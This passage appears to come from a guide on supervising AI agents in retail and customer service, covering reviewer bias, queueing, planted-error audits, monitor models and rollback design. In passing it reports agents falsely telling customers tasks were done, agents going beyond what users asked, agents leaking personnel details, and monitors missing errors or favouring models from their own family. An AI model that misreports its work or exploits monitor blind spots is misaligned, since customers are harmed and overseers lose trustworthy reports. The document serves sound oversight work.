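The largest test of how people review agent actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work with it in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

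Anthropic used this result to argue for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in finding that people did badly. The testers also weren't risking their own code, and a buyer who is responsible for her department's budget may check more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were low from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show how carefully they review, since most commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may need changing more often, or people may read a plan more carefully than a command that comes after dozens of others.

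### Errors that look like finished work

A wrong purchase order rarely looks dangerous. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied coding errors that are similarly inconspicuous. Each of their 36 participants used an agent to complete six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke a requirement. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

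Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they are sure is a poor safeguard. The time they took was a better sign. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. When they caught it, they also spent more of the time not typing, so software that counts clicks and keystrokes could record careful reading as idleness.

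Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if alertness does fade that fast, it is a problem for the invented retailer, whose reviewers see about 99 correct purchase orders for every wrong one.

People without a technical background instead have difficulty deciding whether a helpful-looking action is one they asked for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 34 people approve or refuse each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants allowed 40% of these and 94% of the necessary actions. One of the seven was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly all participants allowed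 and many people would not call an error. Without it, the 40% falls to 32%.

Another 35 participants set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they let through 60% of unrequested actions, a higher share than participants without rules. Some of this group joined later, without random assignment, so the rules may not explain the difference.

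PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the experiment closest to customer service. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not deal with the errors adequately, according to epocrates, a reference service for doctors. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Three-quarters considered the drafts safe.

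### Who reviews, and what a correction costs them

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, asked 2,784 people to check AI readings of emissions figures against tables in company reports. This is much like checking a recorded lead time against a supplier's email. When participants had to supply the right figure after flagging a wrong one, they made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and attitude predicted performance better than age or other demographics.

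Many companies build the same bias into their software. Approving a refund takes one click, while rejecting it means choosing a reason and writing to the customer. A retailer could let the reviewer reject with one click too and have the agent draft the rest.

Expertise helps reviewers up to a point. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four had tested specialists on tasks that matched their work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured a rate of 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and 9.0% among the general public. Yet Biro's doctors were specialists too, answering the kind of message they answer at work. A retailer should probably prefer experienced buyers as reviewers, but it can't assume experience solves the problem.

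### How approval habits change with experience

Experiments last an hour or two, whereas a reviewer may work with the same agent for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code over time. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by their 750th session. Over a similar span, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is a stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping.

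In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still supervise agents but have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. Their interruptions suggest that they are watching, but don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments or how many errors they miss.

These data come mostly from coding, which limits how far they apply to retail. A programmer can usually restore the previous version of a file, so it is reasonable to let the agent run and fix mistakes afterward. That approach is less suited to purchasing, because a buyer can't simply undo an order once a supplier has accepted it.

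More approvals also don't prove that users trust an agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched the prompts off, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. Incident reports show how review fails, but they can't show how often because they leave out the cases in which approval worked.

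### One reviewer and a queue

Suppose the retailer's refund cases reach a single reviewer at random, at an average of 10 an hour. A case takes her five minutes on average, so she can handle 12 an hour and seems to have time to spare. But cases arrive in clusters, and some take much longer than five minutes. For a simple queue, the mean wait in hours before she opens a case is

wait = arrivals ÷ (capacity × (capacity − arrivals))

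With 10 arrivals an hour, the wait is 10 ÷ (12 × 2) hours, or 25 minutes. With 11 it is 55 minutes, so one extra case an hour more than doubles the wait.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently, that review times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), and that she takes cases in order without breaks. It gives a long-run average wait, which an eight-hour day is too short to reach unless cases are left over from the day before.

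She can shorten the queue by spending less time on each case.

| Average time per review | Capacity per hour | Mean wait at 10 an hour | Mean wait at 11 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12 | 25 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 15 | 8 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 20 | 3 minutes | just under 4 minutes |

At 11 cases an hour, saving one minute per review cuts the wait by 44 minutes. The reviewer's manager and the waiting customers notice the shorter wait immediately, but nobody sees that day that she saved the minute by no longer opening the purchase record. In interviews Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one user of AI tools described the same choice, admitting to being less careful when rushing because the work had to get done.

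Adding a second reviewer to the queue would cost $40 an hour and cut the mean wait from 55 minutes to just over one minute, without either reviewer having to work faster. If the retailer won't pay for that, it can send fewer cases to review. Either option is better than leaving one reviewer to keep up by reading less of each case, because then checks are dropped without anyone having decided which ones.

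### What the reviewer needs to see

Some approval prompts make a good decision almost impossible. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves the user essentially guessing. A prompt that showed the lead time from an independent source would have helped with the late kettle order, where the records repeated the agent's wrong figure.

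| The screen shows | For the kettle order |
|---|---|
| The proposed action | Supplier, quantity, total price, and when the order becomes binding |
| The source records | The supplier's email, with "41 days" highlighted beside the agent's entry of 14 |
| The rule that triggered review | The lead time has changed since the last order |
| The alternatives | Another supplier, a smaller order, or asking this supplier to confirm the date |
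| The time to decide | The hour by which the order must go out, with at least 15 minutes left for the review |

The email makes the error visible, and the rule shows the reviewer where to look. The alternatives matter because a reviewer who can only approve or reject may approve a doubtful order rather than leave the shelf empty. They also counteract the narrowing of attention that supervision can cause. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks, but they focused more narrowly on the path the agent had chosen.

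A tidy account of an agent's reasoning can lead reviewers to accept wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge finished answers from a web-browsing agent. The employees recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% when they saw cited evidence, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. The tasks differed between the three designs, which may explain some of the gap.

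The team then built an interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A better interface may therefore speed up review without raising the share of errors caught. For the most expensive orders, the retailer could hide the agent's figure until the reviewer has read the email and typed in the lead time herself. This takes longer but keeps her from simply agreeing with the agent.

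### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

The retailer can measure its reviewers much as Anthropic's vendor did. It takes a correct past order, changes one thing (such as the lead time, the supplier's bank details or a zero in the quantity) and puts the order into the ordinary queue. Software records the reviewer's decision and stops the order from going out. Reviewers should know that the company runs these tests, but not when.

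Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong orders to measure what share of errors reviewers catch. If 1% of real orders are wrong and catching an error in an average $8,000 order saves $2,400, reviewing such an order pays for itself only if reviewers catch at least 42% of errors. At that rate, the expected saving per review (0.01 × 0.42 × $2,400) is about the $10 that a review costs.

| Planted errors caught | Plausible range for the true share (95%) | Is reviewing the average order worth it? |
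|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | 37–63% | Unclear |
| 35 of 50 | 56–81% | Yes |
| 50 of 50 | 93–100% | Yes |

A sample of 50 planted errors is enough to tell whether review is worthwhile, unless the result is close to the break-even catch rate. It is too small to show that reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 70% to 60%, which would take about 350 planted errors before and 350 after. It is also too small to rank individual reviewers. If five reviewers get ten errors each and one of them catches seven, her true catch rate could be anywhere from 40% to 89%. At the coding testers' catch rate of 13.6%, review would save more than it costs only on orders above about $24,500.

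The result also applies only to the kinds of error planted. Reviewers who spot every extra zero may miss every wrong lead time, so the mix should follow the agent's real mistakes. Planting errors may also keep reviewers more alert than usual. The retailer has one wrong purchase order every two days, so adding one a day triples the number reviewers see. Planting one a week would affect them less, but it would take almost a year to reach 50.

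Missed errors are useful for training reviewers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28% of silent defects in the first round. They caught 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions performed. Practice may account for some of the gain.

### When the agent does better alone

Some people argue that companies should stop relying on human approval. *The Authority Gap*, an opinion piece in Security Management by a threat-management director in the aerospace industry, calls the human in the loop a "dangerous fallacy" for fast agents and describes reviewers as a rubber stamp. It offers no data, and Yan's participants clearly weren't rubber-stamping, since they refused 60% of unrequested actions. However, there is stronger evidence against relying on human approval.

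Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. Where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by about a third of a standard deviation. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed this second comparison. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with small human audits, and most of the tasks were probably unlike approving a purchase order. Still, the same researchers published the same finding in 2024, from an almost entirely different set of studies.

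In the coding test, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People refused only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check and the reviewers seem to have caught the same obvious commands. A reviewer adds more when she has information the software lacks, for example because she has just spoken to the supplier. This fits another result from Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although that comparison can't establish cause.

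Review can even increase the number of errors. The retailer pays 300 refunds a day, six of them wrongly. Reviewers who catch 70% of the wrong refunds stop about four. If they also refuse 2% of the 294 correct refunds, they deny about six customers money they are owed, and the daily total rises from six errors to almost eight. Review reduces the total only if reviewers refuse fewer than about 1.4% of correct refunds.

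To find out whether review helps with a given task, a company has to run the same cases with the agent alone, a person alone, and the agent followed by a reviewer. Two experienced employees decide the right answers beforehand. Planted errors show what share the reviewer catches, and ordinary cases show how often she rejects something correct. For refunds, if she wrongly refused none of about 210 correct cases, that would be good evidence that her rate of wrong refusals is below 1.4%. The reviewers must work at their normal pace and with a normal queue, because a test under easier conditions wouldn't measure how well they do their actual job. If the agent alone makes fewer costly errors than the agent with a reviewer, the company should move its reviewers to cases where they do better.

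### Handing the customer to a person

Customers also catch errors, often before any reviewer does. A company can use corrections such as "No, I ordered the blue one" to decide when a member of staff should take over from the agent.

McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at drive-throughs in 2021. Its chief executive told investors that year that the system got about 85% of orders right in ten Chicago restaurants and that staff stepped in on about one in five. The trial with IBM grew to more than 100 restaurants before McDonald's ended it in 2024. By then, customers had posted videos of the system adding food they had not ordered while they tried to correct it. When it ended the trial, McDonald's said it still expected to use voice ordering in its restaurants. Taco Bell, which had put voice AI in more than 500 drive-throughs, told the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that it was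 reconsidering where to use it and might advise busy restaurants to have staff monitor the system and step in.

A small calculation shows why the second correction is a sensible trigger. Suppose a voice agent mishears 5% of what most callers say but 50% of what one caller in ten says, perhaps because of street noise or an accent it handles badly.

| Corrections so far | Chance that this is a difficult call | Chance that the next attempt fails |
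|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 53% | 29% |
| Two | 92% | 46% |

After one correction, the agent will probably succeed if it tries again. After two, its chance of success is close to even, and the caller is already annoyed. Software should count the corrections, because an agent that keeps misunderstanding a caller may also fail to notice that she is correcting it.

The employee who takes over needs to know who the customer is and whether the agent has verified her identity, what she wants, what the agent has checked, paid or promised, and what she has already corrected. Walmart's phone assistant gathers some of this before an associate picks up. A summary written by the agent is convenient but can repeat the misunderstanding that caused the handover. If the agent mistakenly records that she wants a replacement kettle instead of her $60 back, the employee will start with the same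 mistake. The summary should separate the customer's claims from what the records confirm, and the original messages and payment records should come with it.

The agent must also stop acting on the case. If it has a refund request in progress when the employee pays the same refund by hand, the customer is paid twice and gets $120. An employee also has to be available to take the case. Handing a customer over to a 55-minute queue is effectively a refusal, and offering a callback at an agreed time would be more honest.

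Cutting human staff too far can lower the quality of customer service, as happened at Klarna, a Swedish payments company. In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. Siemiatkowski was giving his judgment of quality rather than a measured error rate, but he had little reason to exaggerate the failure of a project he had promoted.

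Companies that automate support can easily misjudge how many people they still need. The agent takes the simple cases, so the ones that reach staff are harder than the old average. If a case takes six minutes instead of five, an employee who used to handle 12 an hour can handle only 10. If 10 arrive every hour, her queue never reaches a stable length.

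## Finding and undoing errors before the customer is affected

A refund to the wrong card leaves the company within seconds, but a supply error can take weeks to reach a customer. In the kettle example, an agent recorded a supplier's new lead time as 14 days instead of 41, so the retailer reordered 27 days late and then promised a customer delivery by Friday. By then the wrong number had been in the records for at least 41 days, so the retailer had had plenty of time to find it.

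### Where the kettle error could be caught

Day 0 is the day when stock fell to 820 kettles and the retailer should have reordered. The retailer reordered on day 27, ran out on day 41 and received the new kettles on day 68. Suppose this supplier's recent deliveries took 33 to 37 days, and it sends a dispatch notice a week before goods arrive.

| Day | Check | What it finds | What the retailer can still do |
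|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or earlier | Range check on the lead time | 14 days is far below any recent delivery | Reorder on time |
| 6 | Stock projection from past deliveries | The 700 kettles left will last 35 days, about as long as a delivery takes | Reorder now, so the shelf is empty for 6 days instead of 27 |
| 28 | Comparison with the supplier's confirmation | The supplier expects to deliver on day 68, but the records give day 41 | Correct the date before any customer hears it, and look for a faster supplier |
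| 34 | Search for missing dispatch notices | The kettles are due in a week, but no notice has come | Call the supplier |
| 41 | Comparison of promised and expected dates | The agent is about to promise day 43, but the supplier confirmed day 68 | Give the customer the right date |
| 44 | Customers' complaints | The first kettles have not arrived | Apologize, and correct the other promises |

A range check misses any error that looks plausible. If this supplier's deliveries had taken anywhere from 10 to 45 days, the check would have accepted 14. It also flags genuine changes, such as a supplier's move to a nearer warehouse, so it should hold the new value until the supplier confirms it. A stock projection has to use the time that deliveries actually took. If it uses the recorded lead time of 14 days, the stock looks sufficient until day 27.

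The two date comparisons work only if the supplier's confirmed date has its own field. If an agent overwrote the old date instead, the record would be correct, but nobody would learn that the order was late or look for a faster supplier.

Adding agents to a chain does not necessarily add checks. In one test in *EAIR* (2026), a study of systems in which several agents work together, specialist agents disclosed personnel details 73 times, and the agent that relayed their answers passed on 70 of them. Later steps stopped some information. In 30 runs, pay figures never reached the person who made the request, but performance ratings did in 21.

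### Matching documents and charting totals

In three-way matching, the accounts department checks each invoice against the order and the record of goods received. If the retailer orders 400 kettles at $20 each, receives 380 and is billed for 400, the software holds the payment because the bill includes $400 for 20 kettles that never arrived.

Three-way matching can't find an error that appears in all three documents. If the agent orders 4,000 kettles by mistake and the supplier delivers and bills 4,000, the documents match. The late kettle order would match too, since its quantity and price were right. Companies often ignore small differences, so a supplier who knows the tolerance is 2% can add $160 to every $8,000 invoice. The method protects the retailer's money more than its customers, because it runs only after the goods arrive.

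A control chart tracks one number over time and raises an alarm when the number moves further from its average than chance would normally explain. The usual limit is three standard deviations. Suppose the retailer issues an average of 300 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 20, so the limits are 240 and 360. If the agent starts paying every refund five times, the count passes 360 before it reaches the daily cap of about 400 average-sized refunds.

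But if wrong refunds double from 6 to 12 a day, the average only rises from 300 to 306, which the chart would almost never detect. Averaging over 100 days reduces the standard deviation to 2, but even then a lasting rise of six would only just reach the limit. The chart also can't detect a fault that sends the normal number of refunds to the wrong people.

Each product needs its own chart of order sizes, because a normal order for kettles would be a huge one for light bulbs. These charts would catch an order with an extra zero but not the late kettle order, which was an ordinary size. If the daily figures follow a normal distribution, each chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days, so a retailer with 50 charts would get one about once a week.

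### Random samples

Matching and charts reveal only the problems that somebody planned for. A person who reads whole cases can notice others, and can estimate the error rate if the cases are chosen at random.

As with test cases, at a 1% error rate the retailer has to read about 300 random cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, because the chance that 299 cases contain no errors is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. If its reviewers notice only 70% of errors, it has to read about 430.

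Reviewing 300 cases at five minutes each takes 25 hours and costs $1,000. The retailer could spread the reviews over 20 days at 15 a day. Sampling stops few errors directly, since even 300 of a single day's 1,000 cases would contain only three of the ten errors on average. Its main use is to measure how well the other checks work, so the sample has to include cases that raised no alarm, and reviewers have to compare them with the original documents.

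### A second model that reads transcripts

A language model monitoring for errors can read every case, which no retailer could afford to pay people to do. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good cases. If 10 of 1,000 cases contain errors, it flags 9 of them along with about 50 of the 990 good cases, so only 15% of its alarms are real.

| Errors in 1,000 cases | Good cases wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
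|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 1 | 5% | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

The monitor is still useful in the first row. Its 59 alarms include nine errors, while 59 random cases would include 0.6 on average. Checking the alarms takes just under five hours and costs about $195. As the agent improves, though, nearly all the alarms become false, and reviewers may stop taking them seriously.

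Published monitors perform well below these assumed figures. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had four models judge 1,240 tau-bench conversations from two agents. The models saw the company rules, the messages and the tool results. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of them but rejected 79% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best balance, but both its error rates were still between 25% and 28%. At those rates, each day it would find seven of the retailer's ten errors and wrongly flag about 250 to 280 good cases.

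Some of these apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. About half of the original airline tasks have known faults, and GPT-6 Sol often objected to a real violation that the answer key ignores. The rules forbid an agent to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn, but one of the agents did so in every conversation. The agents date from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to monitor. In a separate test on 35 coding agents, Li found that the judges accepted failed work more often when it came from a more capable agent. A retailer should therefore retest its monitor on freshly labelled cases whenever it upgrades the agent.

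The bank Nubank tested its monitors this way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with the majority verdict of three analysts. After software tuned the judges' instructions, they matched the analysts' verdict in 73% to 89% of test cases on four questions, such as whether the agent had checked the card-delivery data. One judge with human-written instructions matched it 69% of the time, less often than if it had always given the more common answer.

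### What the monitor needs to see

A monitor that reads only the final reply can't detect a skipped step. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and gave a small model 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one inserted fault each. When the model saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 61% of the faulty runs, but also 33% of the correct ones. When the fault left the reply unchanged, as with a refund paid without an eligibility check, the model flagged the faulty runs exactly as often as the correct originals, so it was responding to the kind of case rather than to the fault.

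When the same model saw every step and had to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones. With only 100 correct runs, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%, or about 36 false alarms a day for the retailer. The model was poor at checking what the agent had told the customer. It always flagged one of four invented promises, but it caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. Eight rules in ordinary code caught every fault in four of the six categories without a false alarm, so a retailer should write those rules first and use the model for the rest.

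*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that missed an error in an answer until the researchers showed it the three passages the answer was based on. In the kettle case, the monitor would need the supplier's email, because the stock record contains the same wrong number as the agent's promise.

Agents also tell customers they have completed actions when they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 tau2-bench runs and found such false claims in 36% of the 1,730 failures. When five models checked a sample of the runs for these claims, the best reached an AUROC of only 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The models tended to accept confident wording as evidence that the work was done. A simple program trained on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on, but it did much worse when moved from airline to retail cases without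 retraining.

Advani also reports that the program found 72% of the false claims by flagging one run in ten, compared with 13% for the best model. The comparison is unfair because nearly half of the runs in the model's test contained false claims, so flagging a tenth of the runs could find at most about 21% of them.

Looking up the facts is a more useful check on an agent's claim than reading the claim more carefully. If the agent writes that it has refunded $60, ordinary code can search the payment system for the refund. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses code to extract the main values from an agent's answer and sends the answer back if none of them appears in any tool result. This catches invented figures, but an answer can pass with only one correct value, or with a wrong date copied from a real record.

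A warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a food-ordering agent for a coffee brand in Singapore, using generated conversations. The system's built-in judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the quality gate failed none of them because it reacted only to crashes and a few fixed tests and never used the notes. The judge also had no category for errors in the cart or in order confirmation, so it filed 113 of 114 such notes under "brand voice". In an earlier batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects and the gate found none. Much of this failure came from how the company had connected the judge, which is easier to fix than the judge itself.

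### When the agent and the monitor share a model

The supervising agent in Project Vend approved many bad requests, which Anthropic attributed to its using the same model as the shop agent. Larger studies support the concern that a supervising model may share the mistakes of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

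AI judges also seem to favour agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded how agents handled complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to agents from its own family. *GAUGE* (2026) measured this advantage at 0.75 points on a seven-point scale for a Claude judge, although the ranking of the agents hardly changed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a detailed scoring guide doesn't remove the bias. Li's results were less consistent, since GPT-5 mini graded the agent from its own developer more harshly than the rival agent.

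A monitor can score an action generously and still catch an error in it, and none of these studies shows how many errors a retailer would miss by using one model for both jobs. Still, as precautions, the retailer can easily choose a monitor from another developer and start it in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models missed risky actions more often when the action appeared as their own earlier turn than when it appeared in a fresh context. Merely telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this effect.

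### Customers as the last detector

Customers know things that no record contains, such as whether a parcel came, but they complain late. The first customer complains on day 44, after Friday has passed. If 20 people a day order the kettle and get a similar promise, about 60 have a false date by then.

Three complaints about the same kettle on one morning are strong evidence of a common cause, but they are easy to overlook among 1,000 cases. Software should therefore group complaints by product, supplier and promised date. Corrections made during a conversation reveal a problem even sooner, and the retailer can count them by the same categories.

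Complaints are also a biased sample of errors. A customer who receives $60 she isn't owed has little reason to write, and one who never gets her refund may not notice until her next bank statement. Letting customers check the result themselves may help. In Advani's data, false claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could test whether the phone worked. Telecoms was the only domain with such a check, so other differences between the tasks could explain the gap. Still, a retailer can easily send a link that shows whether the payment system has sent the refund.

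### Releasing a new version gradually

A company can find many errors before it gives an agent authority to act. In shadow running, the new version receives live cases but only logs the actions it proposes, while the existing system or staff handle the cases, so no customer is exposed to its errors. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes testing with simulated customers before live release, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends shadow running after such tests and before any live use.

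Shadow running works well for single decisions, such as reading a lead time from an email. It is weaker for conversations, because the customer answers the existing agent's questions, not the new one's. It also can't show how the new agent's orders would build up over time, because the stock levels it sees result from orders it didn't place. Comparing the old and new versions also misses errors they share, such as both reading 41 as 14.

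People can stay in control at the next stage. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a support system that first records what staff do, next proposes actions for them to accept or correct, and then acts alone only on steps where it is reliable enough. The corrections also serve as labelled cases, but staff who accept proposals too easily will add wrong labels.

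In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of real cases. Suppose it gets 10% of cases wrong instead of 1%.

| Stage | Cases handled a day | Customers with a wrong result a day | Days to collect 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | 0 | 0 | Less than 1 |
| 1% release | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 5% release | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| Full release | 1,000 | 100 | Less than 1 |

With 1% of traffic, three days give a 95% chance of seeing at least one error from such a bad version, and about three customers are affected instead of 300. Confirming that a good version's error rate is below 1% takes a month. Gupta and colleagues report that Nubank starts new versions with 1–5% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, escalations and errors. When the bank moved its card-delivery agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the new model did not look up the customer's data before answering until the team added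 an explicit instruction to do so. A better model can therefore introduce new errors, and a small release limits how many customers they affect.

The retailer should decide beforehand what will end the trial, as *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends. Otherwise a team that has worked on the new version for months may find reasons to continue.

For purchasing, the retailer should first try the new agent on a few products that have spare stock and a second supplier. Limiting the agent to 1% of supplier emails isn't enough, because if it misreads the one about the kettle, everyone who wants a kettle is affected. The trial also has to last until those orders arrive, because a one-week trial would miss a late delivery that customers notice on day 44.

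### Holding actions and stopping one function

A holding period gives the other checks time to work. If the payment system holds each refund for two hours, software can find five identical payments to one customer before the money is sent. If purchase orders wait until the end of the day, a buyer can see that the agent has written ten orders to the same supplier. A hold without a check only adds delay, and some actions can't wait. A held bakery order may miss its deadline, and the late kettle order would be delayed further.

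When the retailer finds a fault, it needs to stop the affected function without closing the shop. Software teams do this with feature flags, switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent with flags for parts such as document search and answer format. The retailer could have separate flags for quoting delivery dates, paying refunds, changing lead times and sending purchase orders, and could set them for each product where possible. On day 44, it would then stop the agent from quoting delivery dates for the kettle while letting it answer other questions.

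The stop switch has to work outside the agent, for example by making the payment system reject the agent's requests. It also has to stop actions already in the queue, or hundreds of refunds could go out after someone has pressed it. Staff on duty at night and at weekends need permission to use it without calling a manager.

Employees then have to do the work by hand. Reviewing 300 refunds a day takes 25 hours, so it needs at least three full-time employees, and probably more because they must now gather the facts themselves. If the retailer has fewer people, it can decide in advance to pay simple refunds under $30 by a fixed rule and rank the rest by urgency. The ordinary reorder formula can take over purchasing, provided that its lead times don't come from the faulty record. In place of delivery dates, the website can show a fixed message that the shop is checking with the supplier.

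Staff can't take over manually if they can't see the records. When PocketOS lost its database, rental firms had no booking records to work from. A daily copy of open orders, promised dates and suppliers' phone numbers, kept outside the main system, would let the retailer continue for a day or two. Staff should occasionally practise working from it, since people who never process a refund by hand will be slow when they have to.

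### Retrying without doing it twice

Suppose the agent requests a $60 refund and the payment goes through, but the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets an error and tries again, so the customer gets $120. Retrying was sensible, because the agent couldn't tell whether the payment had failed or only the confirmation had been lost.

The solution is to give each intended action an identifier. Ordinary software creates it from the case, the item and the action, and attaches it to every attempt. The payment system stores the identifier with the payment. If a second request has the same identifier, the system returns the first result without paying again. Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Gupta and colleagues require every action tool to be idempotent because models may retry after unclear results. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes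 the same principle in older systems, which combine a stable identity for each request with a lasting record that it is complete.

The method depends on using the same identifier for every attempt. If the model generates a new one each time, the payment system treats a repeated request as a separate refund. If an employee takes over the case and uses a different screen, her payment needs the same identifier too. A repeated request with a different amount should go to a person, because it may be a correction or a mistake. Orders sent to suppliers by email are harder to protect, since the supplier has to notice the repeated order number.

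### Offsetting what cannot be deleted

Some actions can only be offset by a second action, called a compensating action. Database engineers have long used this approach for work that involves several systems. When a customer buys a kettle, the shop might charge her card, reserve the kettle and book a courier. If the courier booking fails, the software releases the kettle and then refunds her, because compensating actions usually run in reverse order. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this approach to agents by storing the inputs and results of each step, together with the action that would offset it.

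The developer should choose the compensating actions in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. RAC instead works from a log of what the agent did. The two systems are rivals, but the argument is sound, because an agent that has just made a mistake is a poor choice to improvise the repair. A compensating action can also fail or cost money, so it needs the same limits and identifiers as the original action.

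| Action | What can offset it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order sent but not accepted | Withdrawing it | Usually little |
| Purchase order accepted | Cancelling it, if the supplier agrees | A fee, or unwanted stock |
| Wrong goods shipped to a customer | A return and a replacement | Postage and lost time |
| Refund to the wrong person | Asking for it back | The loss, if the person refuses |
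| False delivery date | A correction and a choice of remedies | Anything the customer did because she believed it |
| Customer's data sent to a stranger | Nothing | The disclosure |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether their effects can be offset fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. A retailer can use the same classes to decide which actions need a holding period or a person's approval. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a way to roll back an agent's changes in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed, and it recommends linking each external action to the records that justified it. With these links, the retailer could correct the kettle's lead time and immediately list every order and promise based on the wrong figure.

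### Telling customers early

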